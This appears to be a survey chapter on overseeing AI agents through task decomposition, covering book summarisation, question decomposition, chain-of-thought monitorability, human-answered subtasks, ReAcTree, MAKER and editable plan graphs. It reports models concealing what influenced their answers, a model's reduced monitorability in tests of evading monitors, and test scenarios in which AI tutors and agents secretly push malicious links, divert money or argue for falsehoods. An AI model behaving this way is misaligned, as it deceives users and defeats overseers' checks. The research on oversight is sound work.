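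The estimator in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate can record that several subclaims might fail together, but only if they belong to the same split. A supervisor could also rely on fewer papers so that the connections between them are easier to see, but if an agent chooses those papers, the supervisor has to trust its choice.

Bowkis and colleagues concede that dividing a task still helps if people can judge each part correctly more often than they could judge the whole. They leave open how often that is true of safety research. The condition may be too weak when the answer depends on every part. If a task has 20 parts and a judge is right about each one 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, the judge gets all 20 right only 36 percent of the time. If the same judge could assess the whole task correctly 60 percent of the time, they would do better without the tree.

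Researchers can measure this on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts these tasks with and without a method of this kind, and comparing their answers with the experts'.

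## Supervising models through subtasks

The judges in Ought's experiment checked arguments that experts had written. Researchers at OpenAI used a similar idea to train a language model to summarise whole novels, a task that people can judge well only if they have a lot of time. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) reports that a person needed more than 12 hours to read a book and over an hour to summarise it. Training takes tens of thousands of human examples, so the researchers divided the task into pieces that a person could judge in minutes.

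### A novel as a tree of passages

The model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once. An ordinary program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarised each one. It then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until a single summary covered the book. The tree for an average book had about 200 leaves, 20 nodes directly above them, and usually two more levels on top.

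Later passages often make little sense without earlier ones, so each node also received as many summaries of the earlier text as would fit. No node received anything from later in the book.

People gave feedback on one node at a time, either by writing a summary for the model to imitate or by choosing the better of two summaries the model had written. Wu and colleagues trained a second model to predict these choices and used its scores as a reward. The reward for one node didn't depend on what happened elsewhere in the tree.

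Above the leaves, people judged a summary only against the summaries it was made from, not against the book. If a lower summary named the wrong murderer, a higher one that repeated the mistake could still get full marks. Wu and colleagues would have liked people to consult the original text when the summaries were confusing, but decided against it because the model could read so little at once and because it would have complicated the task.

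The tree reduced the human time needed to train the model, but not the time needed to check a finished summary. A person took about four minutes to read a passage and compare two summaries of it, so checking 200 leaves would take about 13 hours, roughly as long as reading the book. Training needed less of people's time because it used only a sample of the nodes. A model trained only on the opening passages of each book and the node above them did about as well on whole books as one trained on nodes from the full tree.

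For the final test, Wu and colleagues did check the whole task, using 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15 percent got a 5, but on average they were much worse than the human ones. Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single level of the tree, because they contained the errors from every level below.

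### What the nodes could not see

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance. The model's input included too little of the chapter to make this clear, and the model wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage.

Other errors appear only when someone reads the parts together. One summary of the novel *In an Instant* begins with a crash that kills a character called Mo. Two paragraphs later, Mo is at a wedding and sends someone to ask her mother to dance. According to a reader of the book, the crash kills the narrator, who then watches over her family as a ghost. Raters reported that the model often confused characters, and Wu and colleagues think that joining summaries probably made this worse.

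Some information may never reach the top-level summary, even if every summary is good. For example, a novel might show two people slowly falling in love through dozens of small gestures. Each gesture is too minor for a chapter summary, so the summaries leave out the love story. Wu and colleagues suggest that a better way of dividing the book might not solve this problem. Mystery novels pose a related problem, because a detail in chapter two may not look important until the last chapter.

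If the final summary contains a suspicious fact, a supervisor can trace it down through the tree to the original passage. Omissions are harder to trace because a summary that leaves out a love story, for example, has no sentence about it to start from.

People also agreed with each other less often when the summaries they were working from were less coherent, so their judgements were less reliable. A supervisor who looks only at the upper levels of a tree could have the same trouble when the work underneath has gone badly.

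### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

Showing a model only part of a task can also protect it from information that should not affect its answer. If a user says which answer they favour, the model may adopt it and then write reasoning that never mentions the user's opinion. An agent that sees only a subquestion doesn't see that opinion, so it can't be swayed by it.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether breaking a question into subquestions makes a model's reasoning more faithful (*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, 2023). Reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer, which is separate from whether the reasoning is correct or sounds good.

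They compared three ways of answering a question, such as whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore:

- **Chain of thought.** The model reasons step by step in one piece of text and then answers.
- **Subquestions in one context.** The model asks itself when each band formed and answers both subquestions, all in the same text.
- **Subquestions in separate contexts.** The model writes the subquestions, and fresh copies answer them without seeing the original question. The model may use these answers to write further subquestions. At the end, it receives all the subquestions and answers and uses them to answer the original question.

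The researchers couldn't read the model's actual reasoning, so they measured faithfulness indirectly. In one test, they inserted a mistake into a step, had the model continue, and checked whether the final answer changed. A model that kept its answer was probably not relying on the stated reasoning. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer. If accuracy dropped and the reasoning didn't mention the suggestion, something a reader could not see had influenced the model.

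| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed after a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Most of the improvement in the mistake test came from writing subquestions, since the two methods that did so had similar results. In the suggestion test, writing subquestions in one context made the model slightly easier to sway than ordinary chain of thought did, and only separate contexts protected it. Even then, the user's suggestion had some influence, probably because the model still saw it when writing the subquestions and when combining the answers.

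In a third test, Radhakrishnan and colleagues cut the model's reasoning short and asked for an answer. With separate contexts, the model needed more of its reasoning before it settled on its final answer. They found no clear difference between the methods in a fourth test, which used example questions whose correct answer was always "A".

Answering subquestions in separate contexts was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. The model got 79.7 percent right when given worked examples but writing no reasoning. Chain of thought raised that by 6.3 points and separate contexts raised it by 2.1, a third as much. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without the original question, then asked it again instead of fixing it.

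The experiment used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and one model from 2023, so the size of the trade-off may be quite different today. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought that training a model to divide questions might reduce the trade-off. The direction of the result still makes sense for goal trees. When separate copies answer the subquestions, the tree controls part of the work, so a supervisor's correction to a leaf is more likely to change the result, as is an unnoticed mistake in one.

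### Stated reasoning in newer models

Developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 such open-weight models. He added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion from the user or metadata that gave an answer away. The hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases, and Young checked whether the model's reasoning in those cases acknowledged the hint.

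The rate at which models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers ranged from 39.7 percent for one model to 89.9 percent for another. Tests in 2025 had found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. These rates depend heavily on the scoring method. In other work, Young applied three methods to the same cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 53.9 percent when the hint was a user's suggestion.

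A keyword search found acknowledgements of an influence in about 87.5 percent of the private reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. A supervisor who sees only each agent's answer could therefore miss an influence that the agent acknowledged in its reasoning. The same problem would arise if an orchestrator passed on only the results of subtasks.

Even when the reasoning is complete, a reader may not be able to tell which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by rerunning a model many times from different points in its reasoning. If *V* is the share of runs that reach the original answer from just before a step, and *Q* is the share from just after it, the importance of the step is

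*A* = *Q* − *V*.

In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to look for an error, in two sentences that look equally important on the page. The first time, it wondered whether it had set the problem up wrongly, and its chance of reaching its final answer didn't change. The second time, it questioned the coordinates of one point and found a wrong sign. That chance rose from about 52 to 94 percent, so *A* was 0.42.

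Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the limit set by the data. A model trained for this task came close to that limit on solutions with a wrong final answer, but did poorly on correct ones. Most of the measurements come from maths problems and small models (at most 8 billion parameters), so they don't show how readable the largest models are. Rerunning the model, as Debrief did with its simulated pilot, gives better evidence than reading the text, but it takes thousands of runs for a single long solution.

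A model's reasoning can help someone catch misbehaviour even when it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can work far better than watching only actions and outputs. Such monitoring may be getting harder. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. OpenAI says the evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to try.

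### Giving people the uncertain subtasks

In all these experiments, a model did the subtasks and people or programs judged the results. A supervisor could also answer some subtasks. In May 2026, researchers in SPAR, an AI safety research programme, published a test of this with GPT-5-mini.

GPT-5-mini divided each question into subtasks, answered each one and stated its confidence in the answer. If its confidence was below 0.8, a person had to answer that subtask. The person could also comment on the others. The model then combined the answers and any comments into a final answer. On average, it produced about nine subtasks per question and sent a fifth of them to people.

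The questions came from existing datasets. FACTS Search has factual questions that need web searches, QuALITY has questions about long stories, and Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from many disciplines. BIG-Bench has reasoning puzzles, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions. In the other three, people read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work and decided whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. In Hidden Agenda, a tutor tries to get users to do something unsafe. In SHADE-Arena, agents have a secret harmful task, and in Web of Lies, assistants argue for false answers.

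The researchers selected 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. They used some to calibrate their methods and reported results for the other 122. The participants were paid online workers, not experts, and different people worked with and without the subtasks. The table shows how many questions were answered correctly by majority vote, calculated from the published percentages. The last column covers a slightly larger set of questions, including pilot rounds.

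| Dataset | Questions | People alone | GPT-5-mini alone | With subtasks | Subtasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 48.6% |
| QuALITY | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 32.6% |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 23.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 21.2% |
| Hidden Agenda | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4.0% |
| SHADE-Arena | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.3% |
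| Web of Lies | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Total | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 | 20.0% |

Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on FACTS Search, 25 on QuALITY and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam. These gains amount to only two, four and two more correct answers, respectively.

FACTS Search is the most convincing case. Its questions often combine several facts, such as who joined a council in the year two other events happened. A person can look up each fact without knowing the others, and the model requested help with nearly half of them. The combined answers scored higher than those from either the people or the model alone.

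The larger gain on QuALITY has little to do with human supervision. People received almost none of the subtasks, and the final score was the same as GPT-5-mini's without any subtasks. The simplest explanation is that the gain came from replacing people with the model, not from dividing the question, which the researchers suggest focused attention on the right passages.

On GPQA Diamond, the questions required several kinds of expert knowledge at once, and the score fell from six to one. In some cases the model answered every subtask with at least 0.9 confidence, asked nobody for help, and got the final answer wrong. No later step checked the work as a whole. The comparison is also flawed because the correct answer was always the first option. People chose the first option 38 percent of the time on this dataset, compared with 21 percent on other multiple-choice questions, so the score for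 people alone may be too high.

In a simpler form of help from the same research, people saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. This raised individual accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's own answer was right. When the model's answer was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and people adopted one of the model's suggestions 61 percent of the time, showing overreliance (accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong).

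The subtasks didn't produce the same overreliance, which the researchers suggest was because people answered them without seeing the model's answers. However, they also describe an interface that displayed the model's answer to each subtask. The lack of overreliance may also be less impressive than it sounds, since people had little influence on many of the final answers.

### Why the method failed to detect deception

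The method got none of the 17 deception questions right. People alone had got nine right, and GPT-5-mini alone had got 14.

After reading the subtasks, the researchers suggest an explanation, which is that the subtasks covered what the conversation was about but left out the question people were supposed to answer. In one Hidden Agenda conversation, a tutor secretly tries to get the user to click a malicious link while they discuss gardening. GPT-5-mini divided this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In a SHADE-Arena case, an agent secretly moves money to an unauthorised account. The 14 subtasks were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and the model answered all of them confidently. No subtask in either case was to check whether the tutor or the agent was behaving suspiciously.

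This conjecture is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the subtasks and running the questions again. Seventeen questions are also too few to show what went wrong, though they are enough to show that the error was systematic. Someone who flipped a coin for each yes-or-no answer would get all 17 wrong about once in 131,000 attempts.

A bias towards "not suspicious" would not fully explain the score, because that answer would be right for the honest records, which make up about a third of the three datasets. Either the 17 questions happened to include no honest records, or some of the final answers didn't address the question. Answers that missed the question would fit the conjecture well, because a model that combines ten pieces of gardening advice may just produce more gardening advice. They would also fit a software fault that dropped the original question. Reading the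 17 final answers would help to separate these possibilities.

The logic puzzles in BIG-Bench somewhat support the conjecture. In some of them, GPT-5-mini translated each person's statement into formal logic with complete confidence but created no subtask for solving the puzzle, so the leaves again left out the step that determined the answer. Web of Lies fits the conjecture less well. In the example the researchers give, the subtasks checked the false claim, and the two that went to people concerned sources and other possible motives. That should have made the deception easier to notice, yet all four answers were wrong.

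Adding the missing question might not be enough, because the method refers a question to a person only when the model's confidence is low. On the deception datasets, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The model could have answered "Is this assistant deceiving the user?" incorrectly with a confidence of 0.95, and the method would not have referred the question to a person. People were better than the model at noticing some kinds of manipulation, such as a tutor steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, so the method could fail to refer questions that they would answer better.

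The researchers propose telling the model to write subtasks that evaluate behaviour, such as whether the assistant's actions in one part of a conversation match its stated goal. They also suggest showing people the full conversation with suspicious parts highlighted. A fair test would run the same deception questions with the original subtasks, with an added subtask about deception that the model answers, and with a person always answering that added subtask. If only the last version worked, the lack of a subtask about deception would explain just part of the failure, and the rule for when to ask a person would explain the rest.

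## Agents that run on a decomposition

Oota and colleagues found that language models often write a plan and then depart from it. In ReAcTree and MAKER, two systems released in November 2025, ordinary program code decides which subtask runs next, so the decomposition controls the work. ReAcTree builds a small tree of subgoals while a simulated robot does housework. MAKER splits one long puzzle into more than a million single moves.

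### A tree that grows during the work

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ReAcTree*, built their tree from two kinds of node. An agent node is a language model with one subgoal. At each step it can write down some reasoning, carry out an action such as opening a fridge, or expand. To expand, it splits its subgoal into smaller ones and chooses a control-flow node to run them. There are three types, taken from behaviour trees, a format that robotics programmers use to control robots:

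| Control-flow node | How it runs the subgoals | When it reports success |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | In order, until one fails | All succeed |
| Fallback | In order, until one succeeds | One succeeds |
| Parallel | All of them, one after another | Most succeed |

A hierarchical task network planner takes its task decompositions from a library of stored methods, but here the model generates each one as needed.

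In one task, the robot had to make sure there was wine and juice on the coffee table. The first agent node expanded into two parallel subgoals, one for each drink. The wine node expanded into a sequence: find the wine and pick it up, then put it on the table. The robot hadn't seen any wine yet, so the next node expanded into a fallback that tried the kitchen, the living room and the bedroom. The kitchen node opened two fridges and eight cabinets before it reported failure. The wine was in the bedroom, and a flat agent given the same task never left the kitchen.

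Each agent node receives its own subgoal, the goal directly above it and the subgoals beside it. The nodes also share two memories. Working memory records where movable objects are, and the program updates it whenever any node sees one. For example, the node that searched the kitchen for wine saw juice near a fridge, so the node assigned to find juice could look up the location instead of searching again. Episodic memory holds attempts at earlier subgoals from training tasks that ended well, and each node starts with the most similar ones as examples.

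Choi and colleagues compared ReAcTree with ReAct, a flat agent that keeps its reasoning and actions for the whole task in one growing record. They used WAH-NL, a set of 100 test tasks in simulated multi-room homes, and gave both agents the same limit of 200 decisions. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed with two sizes of Qwen 2.5, a 2024 model.

| Memory | ReAct, 72B | ReAcTree, 72B | ReAct, 7B | ReAcTree, 7B |
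|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 31 | 7 | 2 |
| Working only | 18 | 47 | 6 | 1 |
| Episodic only | 26 | 48 | 10 | 18 |
| Both | 31 | 61 | 13 | 37 |

The tree roughly doubled the larger model's success rate but made the smaller model worse unless that model had relevant examples to follow. Fallback nodes were responsible for much of the gain. The larger model still completed 61 percent of tasks without parallel nodes, but only 46 percent when fallback nodes were also removed, leaving only sequences. On ALFRED, a benchmark of shorter, single-room tasks, the gains were smaller, about 5 to 7 percentage points for two sizes of another model, LLaMA 3.1, in unfamiliar rooms.

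The tree's own reports of success are less reliable than these figures, which come from checking the state of the simulated home. An agent node that expands never gets another turn. It passes its control-flow node's report up the tree, so no node compares the combined result with the goal. If the task is to put a plate, a fork and two glasses on the table, a parallel node that gets only three of the four items there still reports success.

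A missing subgoal would go unnoticed in the same way. Given the instruction to put a cooked potato slice in the fridge, ReAcTree produced four subgoals: get a knife, slice the potato, cook it, and put it in the fridge. If the cooking step were missing, the other three could all succeed, and the tree would return success with a raw slice in the fridge.

Of the 39 tasks that the larger model failed, Choi and colleagues attributed 13 to poor searching, 12 to mistakes in execution, 10 to vague instructions such as a request for "2 drinks", and 4 to missing or wrong subgoals. Few failures came from subgoals, but the task instructions nearly spell the subgoals out. ReAcTree cannot revise a bad decomposition once it has made one.

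### A million moves, one at a time

The Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models that write out the whole solution in one go can solve it with five or six discs but fail with more. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports the same failure with ten discs even when the prompt gives an explicit rule for every move, and its data fit a model in which small random errors accumulate. An agent that gets each move right 99 percent of the time has about a 1 in 29,000 chance of making all 1,023 moves that ten discs require without an error.

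Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave every move to a separate model call. Each call received the previous move, the current position and a rule that people had supplied:

- If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disc, move the smallest disc one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is.

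The model returned a move and the resulting position, which the program passed to the next call. For each move, the program kept sampling answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers of more than 750 tokens and answers in the wrong format, including positions with a missing disc, because these are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones.

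With GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. One close call was step 10,241, which took 18 votes because some answers misread which end of a list was the top of a peg and moved disc 13 instead of disc 2. The program counts votes together only if both the move and the resulting position match. The mistaken answers gave different positions, so their votes were split.

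### The voting formula

Suppose there are only two possible answers. Each vote is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and voting stops when one answer is *k* votes ahead. Say the right answer wins with *w* + *k* votes to *w*. Any particular order of those votes has probability

*p*^(*w*+*k*) (1 − *p*)^*w*.

Now swap every vote. The wrong answer wins by the same margin, with probability

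*p*^*w* (1 − *p*)^(*w*+*k*).

The first probability is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times the second, whatever *w* is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has a swapped partner that the wrong answer wins, so the same ratio holds for their total chances of winning. These must add up to 1, so the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

For all *s* steps to succeed, the right answer has to win *s* times, which has probability

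(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*).

This agrees with the formula in Meyerson and colleagues' paper for one move per agent, which they took from a classic problem about a gambler who bets until either winning or losing a fixed amount. They treat two answers as the worst case, because several different wrong answers would divide the wrong votes. With *p* = 0.99 and 1,048,575 moves, the formula gives:

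| Margin *k* | Chance of a wrong decision on one move | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero |
| 3 | About 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | About 1 in 96 million | 99% |

If a model gets one answer in 100 wrong, increasing the margin by one vote makes a wrong decision 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a margin only one vote larger. MAKER could use a margin of three because GPT-4.1-mini was more accurate than that. With one error in 1,000 answers, a margin of three gives about a 99.9 percent chance of success.

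The method depends on very small steps because votes count toward the same answer only when they match exactly. If each agent made 1,000 moves at a time with 99 percent accuracy per move, two attempts would hardly ever agree. The whole task would then cost about 23,000 times as much, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

### Votes that repeat the same mistake

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step, so high average accuracy isn't enough. In a task with 195 steps, a model that is always right on 194 of them and right 40 percent of the time on the other has an average accuracy of 99.7 percent. Putting that average into the formula with a margin of three predicts near-certain success, but the right answer wins the hard step only 23 percent of the time. Raising the margin to ten reduces this to under 2 percent, because more votes make the more common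 answer more likely to win.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which *n* red and *n* blue pieces on a line must swap places. They gave o4-mini the best strategy and asked for one move at a time. The table shows how often the model solved the puzzle.

| Pieces of each colour | Moves | One answer per move | Voting, margin of three | With lookahead |
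|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

A method that worked for a million moves in one puzzle failed within 200 in another. On the hardest moves, o4-mini miscounted long rows of same-coloured pieces and left one out. It usually made the same mistake when asked again.

The last column shows Pushkin and Abbé's remedy. When the first votes on a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from the current position and from the one before it. The program discards predictions that contradict moves already made and takes a vote among the rest. With 13 pieces of each colour, this used nearly five times as many tokens as plain voting. It worked because the model saw more than one step at a time, which MAKER's design avoids.

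Meyerson and colleagues looked for repeated mistakes before the full run. They tested GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. This is good evidence that hard moves were rare. But the sample covered only about 1 percent of the moves, so it would probably have missed a single hard move, which can be enough to ruin the task.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* has a formula for how much related votes are worth. If *N* votes are each right with probability *p* and have an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the share that is right is, according to *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026),

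*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) / *N*.

With a correlation of 0.2, 100 votes are worth about five independent ones by this measure, and so are 1,000.

Correlated mistakes do less damage when they occur at different steps than when they occur among votes on the same step. The chance that at least one step goes wrong is never more than the sum of the chances for each step, even if mistakes at different steps are correlated. With *p* = 0.99 and a margin of four, that sum is about 1.1 percent. But it relies on a 1 in 96 million chance of error at each step, and that figure is wrong if votes on the same step tend to fail together.

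Mixing different models might help. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models mostly had trouble with different steps in Checkers Jumping. Evidence from other tasks is less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than by chance, and that accurate models do this more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting provides no way to identify which one.

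### Following a wrong rule perfectly

Votes can correct mistakes in carrying out the rule, but not the rule itself. The rule in MAKER's prompt works only for an even number of discs. Suppose someone reuses it for three discs, which start on the left peg and must end up on the right one. Clockwise means from left to middle to right and back to left.

| Move | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
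| Start | 1, 2, 3 | | |
| 1. Disc 1 to the middle | 2, 3 | 1 | |
| 2. Disc 2 to the right | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Disc 1 to the right | 3 | | 1, 2 |
| 4. Disc 3 to the middle | | 3 | 1, 2 |
| 5. Disc 1 to the left | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6. Disc 2 to the middle | 1 | 2, 3 | |
| 7. Disc 1 to the middle | | 1, 2, 3 | |

All seven moves are legal and follow the rule, so each passes its local check, but the tower ends up on the wrong peg. With *p* = 0.99 and a margin of three, the chance of this outcome is over 99.999 percent. A larger margin would make it even more likely, because the formula gives the probability that the agents follow the rule, whether or not the rule leads to the goal. Changing "clockwise" to "anticlockwise" fixes all seven moves.

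Meyerson and colleagues set this problem aside to study execution alone. Their result therefore assumes that people have supplied a correct decomposition. It also assumes that the previous move and the current position are enough to judge the next move. That is true of the Tower of Hanoi, but a lawyer couldn't judge one clause of a contract from the clause before it alone.

In a preliminary experiment, agents proposed ways to split up multiplication problems and voted on the proposals. As the number of votes required to win increased, GPT-4.1-mini reached a perfect score on five-digit numbers and about 95 percent on six-digit ones. Voting can remove an occasional bad split, but not one that most voters favour.

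Some newer systems for mathematical proofs check the decomposition separately. In *Maestro* (2026), a judge reviews each proposed set of intermediate results before any agent starts proving them. Among other things, it checks whether they divide the difficulty or only move it elsewhere. The judge is itself a language model, so it may miss the same problems as the agents whose plans it reviews. *QED* (2026) describes a system that can respond to a failed proof by trying the same plan again, revising it or making a new one.

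### What a supervisor could read

Reading MAKER's solution at one second per move would take 12 days without a break. A supervisor who wants to know whether the plan is sound should check the rule instead, which takes less than a minute to read. They could test it with ordinary code on two, three and four discs, and would immediately discover the problem with odd numbers of discs.

MAKER has no levels between the goal and the individual moves, but a supervisor could add some. The largest disc moves exactly once, at move 524,288, and just before that the other 19 discs should all be on the middle peg. If the final position were wrong, the supervisor could find a faulty move in about 20 comparisons by searching from the top down, as in a goal tree, and halving the part left to check each time. This works because a program can calculate the correct position after any number of moves, which is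 rarely possible for research or office work.

A supervisor could also use vote counts to decide where to look, since a move that takes 18 votes deserves attention. But the counts wouldn't expose a mistake that every vote repeats. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. When at least 80 percent of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time.

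ReAcTree's subgoals are in plain language and few enough to read, so a person would probably notice a missing subgoal such as "cook the potato", but only during the work, because the tree doesn't exist beforehand. A small study of robot programming, *User Experience of the CoSTAR System for Instruction of Collaborative Robots* (2017), provides some evidence that people can follow such trees. Users found behaviour trees easy to understand, but many had trouble reusing trees they hadn't made themselves, which are the only kind a ReAcTree supervisor would read.

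The shared memory makes the tree harder to read. *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures* (2021) calls a control structure readable when its visual layout corresponds closely to the behaviour it produces. It shows that adding variables to behaviour trees lets them express more but makes them somewhat less readable. ReAcTree's record of object locations has a similar effect. A node labelled "find the juice" may search three rooms or go straight to the fridge, depending on a record that isn't in the tree.

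Neither paper tested human oversight. Meyerson and colleagues argue that agents with tiny, clearly defined tasks would be easier to audit and less able to work together to cause harm. Their argument is plausible for an agent that sees only the positions of 20 discs, but auditing its moves one by one would not reveal that the agents were moving the tower to the wrong peg.

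## Plan graphs that users can edit

ReAcTree creates its subgoals during the work, so nobody can change them beforehand. Three research tools show the user an orchestrator's plan before the agents start and let the user edit it. AIPOM and its successor AMBIPOM, both from Megagon Labs, show a plan graph. OrchVis, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, shows a goal tree with the plan graph beneath it. It also uses a program to test the agents' results against written conditions.

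### A chat beside a graph

*AIPOM* (Kim, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a screen with two panels. The user chats with the orchestrator in one and sees the plan as a graph in the other. Each subtask has a card with its description, agent, inputs and outputs, and arrows connect the cards. The user's request appears above the graph, but the screen shows no goals between the request and the subtasks, so the user has to work out what each subtask is for.

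Users can change a plan by writing a comment and letting a language model rewrite the plan, by editing the cards and arrows themselves, or by making a rough edit and asking the model to complete it. They can also run one card at a time and overwrite its result before other agents use it.

In one example, a user wants a machine learning job in Atlanta. The plan has one agent search for jobs, another extract the details and a third write a summary. The user sees that the search returned only five jobs and raises the limit to ten. She then notices a job in Palo Alto, California, and asks for a filter, which the model adds as a new step. In another example, an agent working on a maths problem multiplies a price by 60 instead of 60 percent. Both users find the mistakes by running their plans and reading the results on the cards.

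Kim and colleagues tested the three kinds of correction on plans for school maths problems. They broke each correct plan with a single change and had GPT-4o repair it. Restoring a missing step was the hardest repair. After such repairs, the plans gave the right answer 71 percent of the time with a detailed written instruction, 68 percent with a vague one, and 94 percent when the model completed a card that had already been added to the graph. On arithmetic problems with more complex connections, the figures were 20, 6 and 11 percent. For simpler faults, such as a missing arrow, editing the graph always worked because the edit was the whole repair, so the test assumed that the user already knew what was wrong.

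A pilot study with nine people from an industry research lab came closer to testing whether users can find a fault. Each person looked at 12 faulty plans, four under each of three conditions. They accepted 8 of 36 faulty plans when they read them as text, 4 of 36 when they saw a graph and commented in writing, and none when they edited the graph. The conditions differed much less in final results, with the corrected plans giving the right answer in 29, 31 and 32 cases. Every plan was faulty, so the study couldn't show whether people who edit graphs also make unnecessary changes to plans that were fine.

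### Thirteen people repairing faulty plans

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added two kinds of control in AMBIPOM. With targeted feedback, the user selects cards and comments on them, and the model rewrites only those cards. Users can also merge several cards or split one in two, by hand or with the model's help.

Thirteen people used AMBIPOM and a simpler version without these controls. They answered four questions with each, such as how far apart two basketball players were born, or how many chapters the *Harry Potter* books have on average. Each question came with a plan that could contain errors, and participants had to repair the plan and produce the right answer. The number of correct answers below is calculated from the published proportions.

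| | Basic controls | With the advanced controls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37 of 52 | 33 of 52 |
| Essential steps in the final plan (out of 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Average time per question | 8.2 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| Average number of editing operations | 30 | 45 |
| Mental effort of editing the graph (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The advanced controls made editing feel easier but didn't produce better plans. A difference of four answers is too small to show that the controls did harm.

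With either version, the final plans contained nearly every essential step, yet about a third of the answers were wrong. A supervisor who checked only for the right steps would have approved most of these plans. The true error rate may be higher, because some questions were graded leniently. For example, an answer about average university tuition only had to look reasonable.

Ten of the 13 participants reviewed the plan card by card before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to change. Both groups then repeatedly made broad changes with written comments, fixed details by hand and ran the plan again. Of the 178 written comments, 169 gave the model a specific instruction, such as to split a particular card. The other nine described a problem and left the solution to the model, so the participants did most of the diagnosis themselves.

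Participants chose their controls partly according to risk. One said that asking the model to revise the whole plan was like "rolling a dice" and worried that it would ruin a plan that mostly worked. Another wanted the screen to show what had changed after each revision. *Plover* (2026) describes a later tool for agents that operate software through its graphical interface. The tool labels each plan as a draft, a proposal or locked, because people in an earlier study had struggled to keep track of changes.

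He and colleagues also noticed that participants checked less as the sessions went on. Early on, people recalculated numbers and read the agents' intermediate results. Later, when they were tired and wanted to finish, they often accepted answers that looked plausible. The full study took each person between 70 and 171 minutes, which is short compared with a working day. The researchers don't report how many checks people made.

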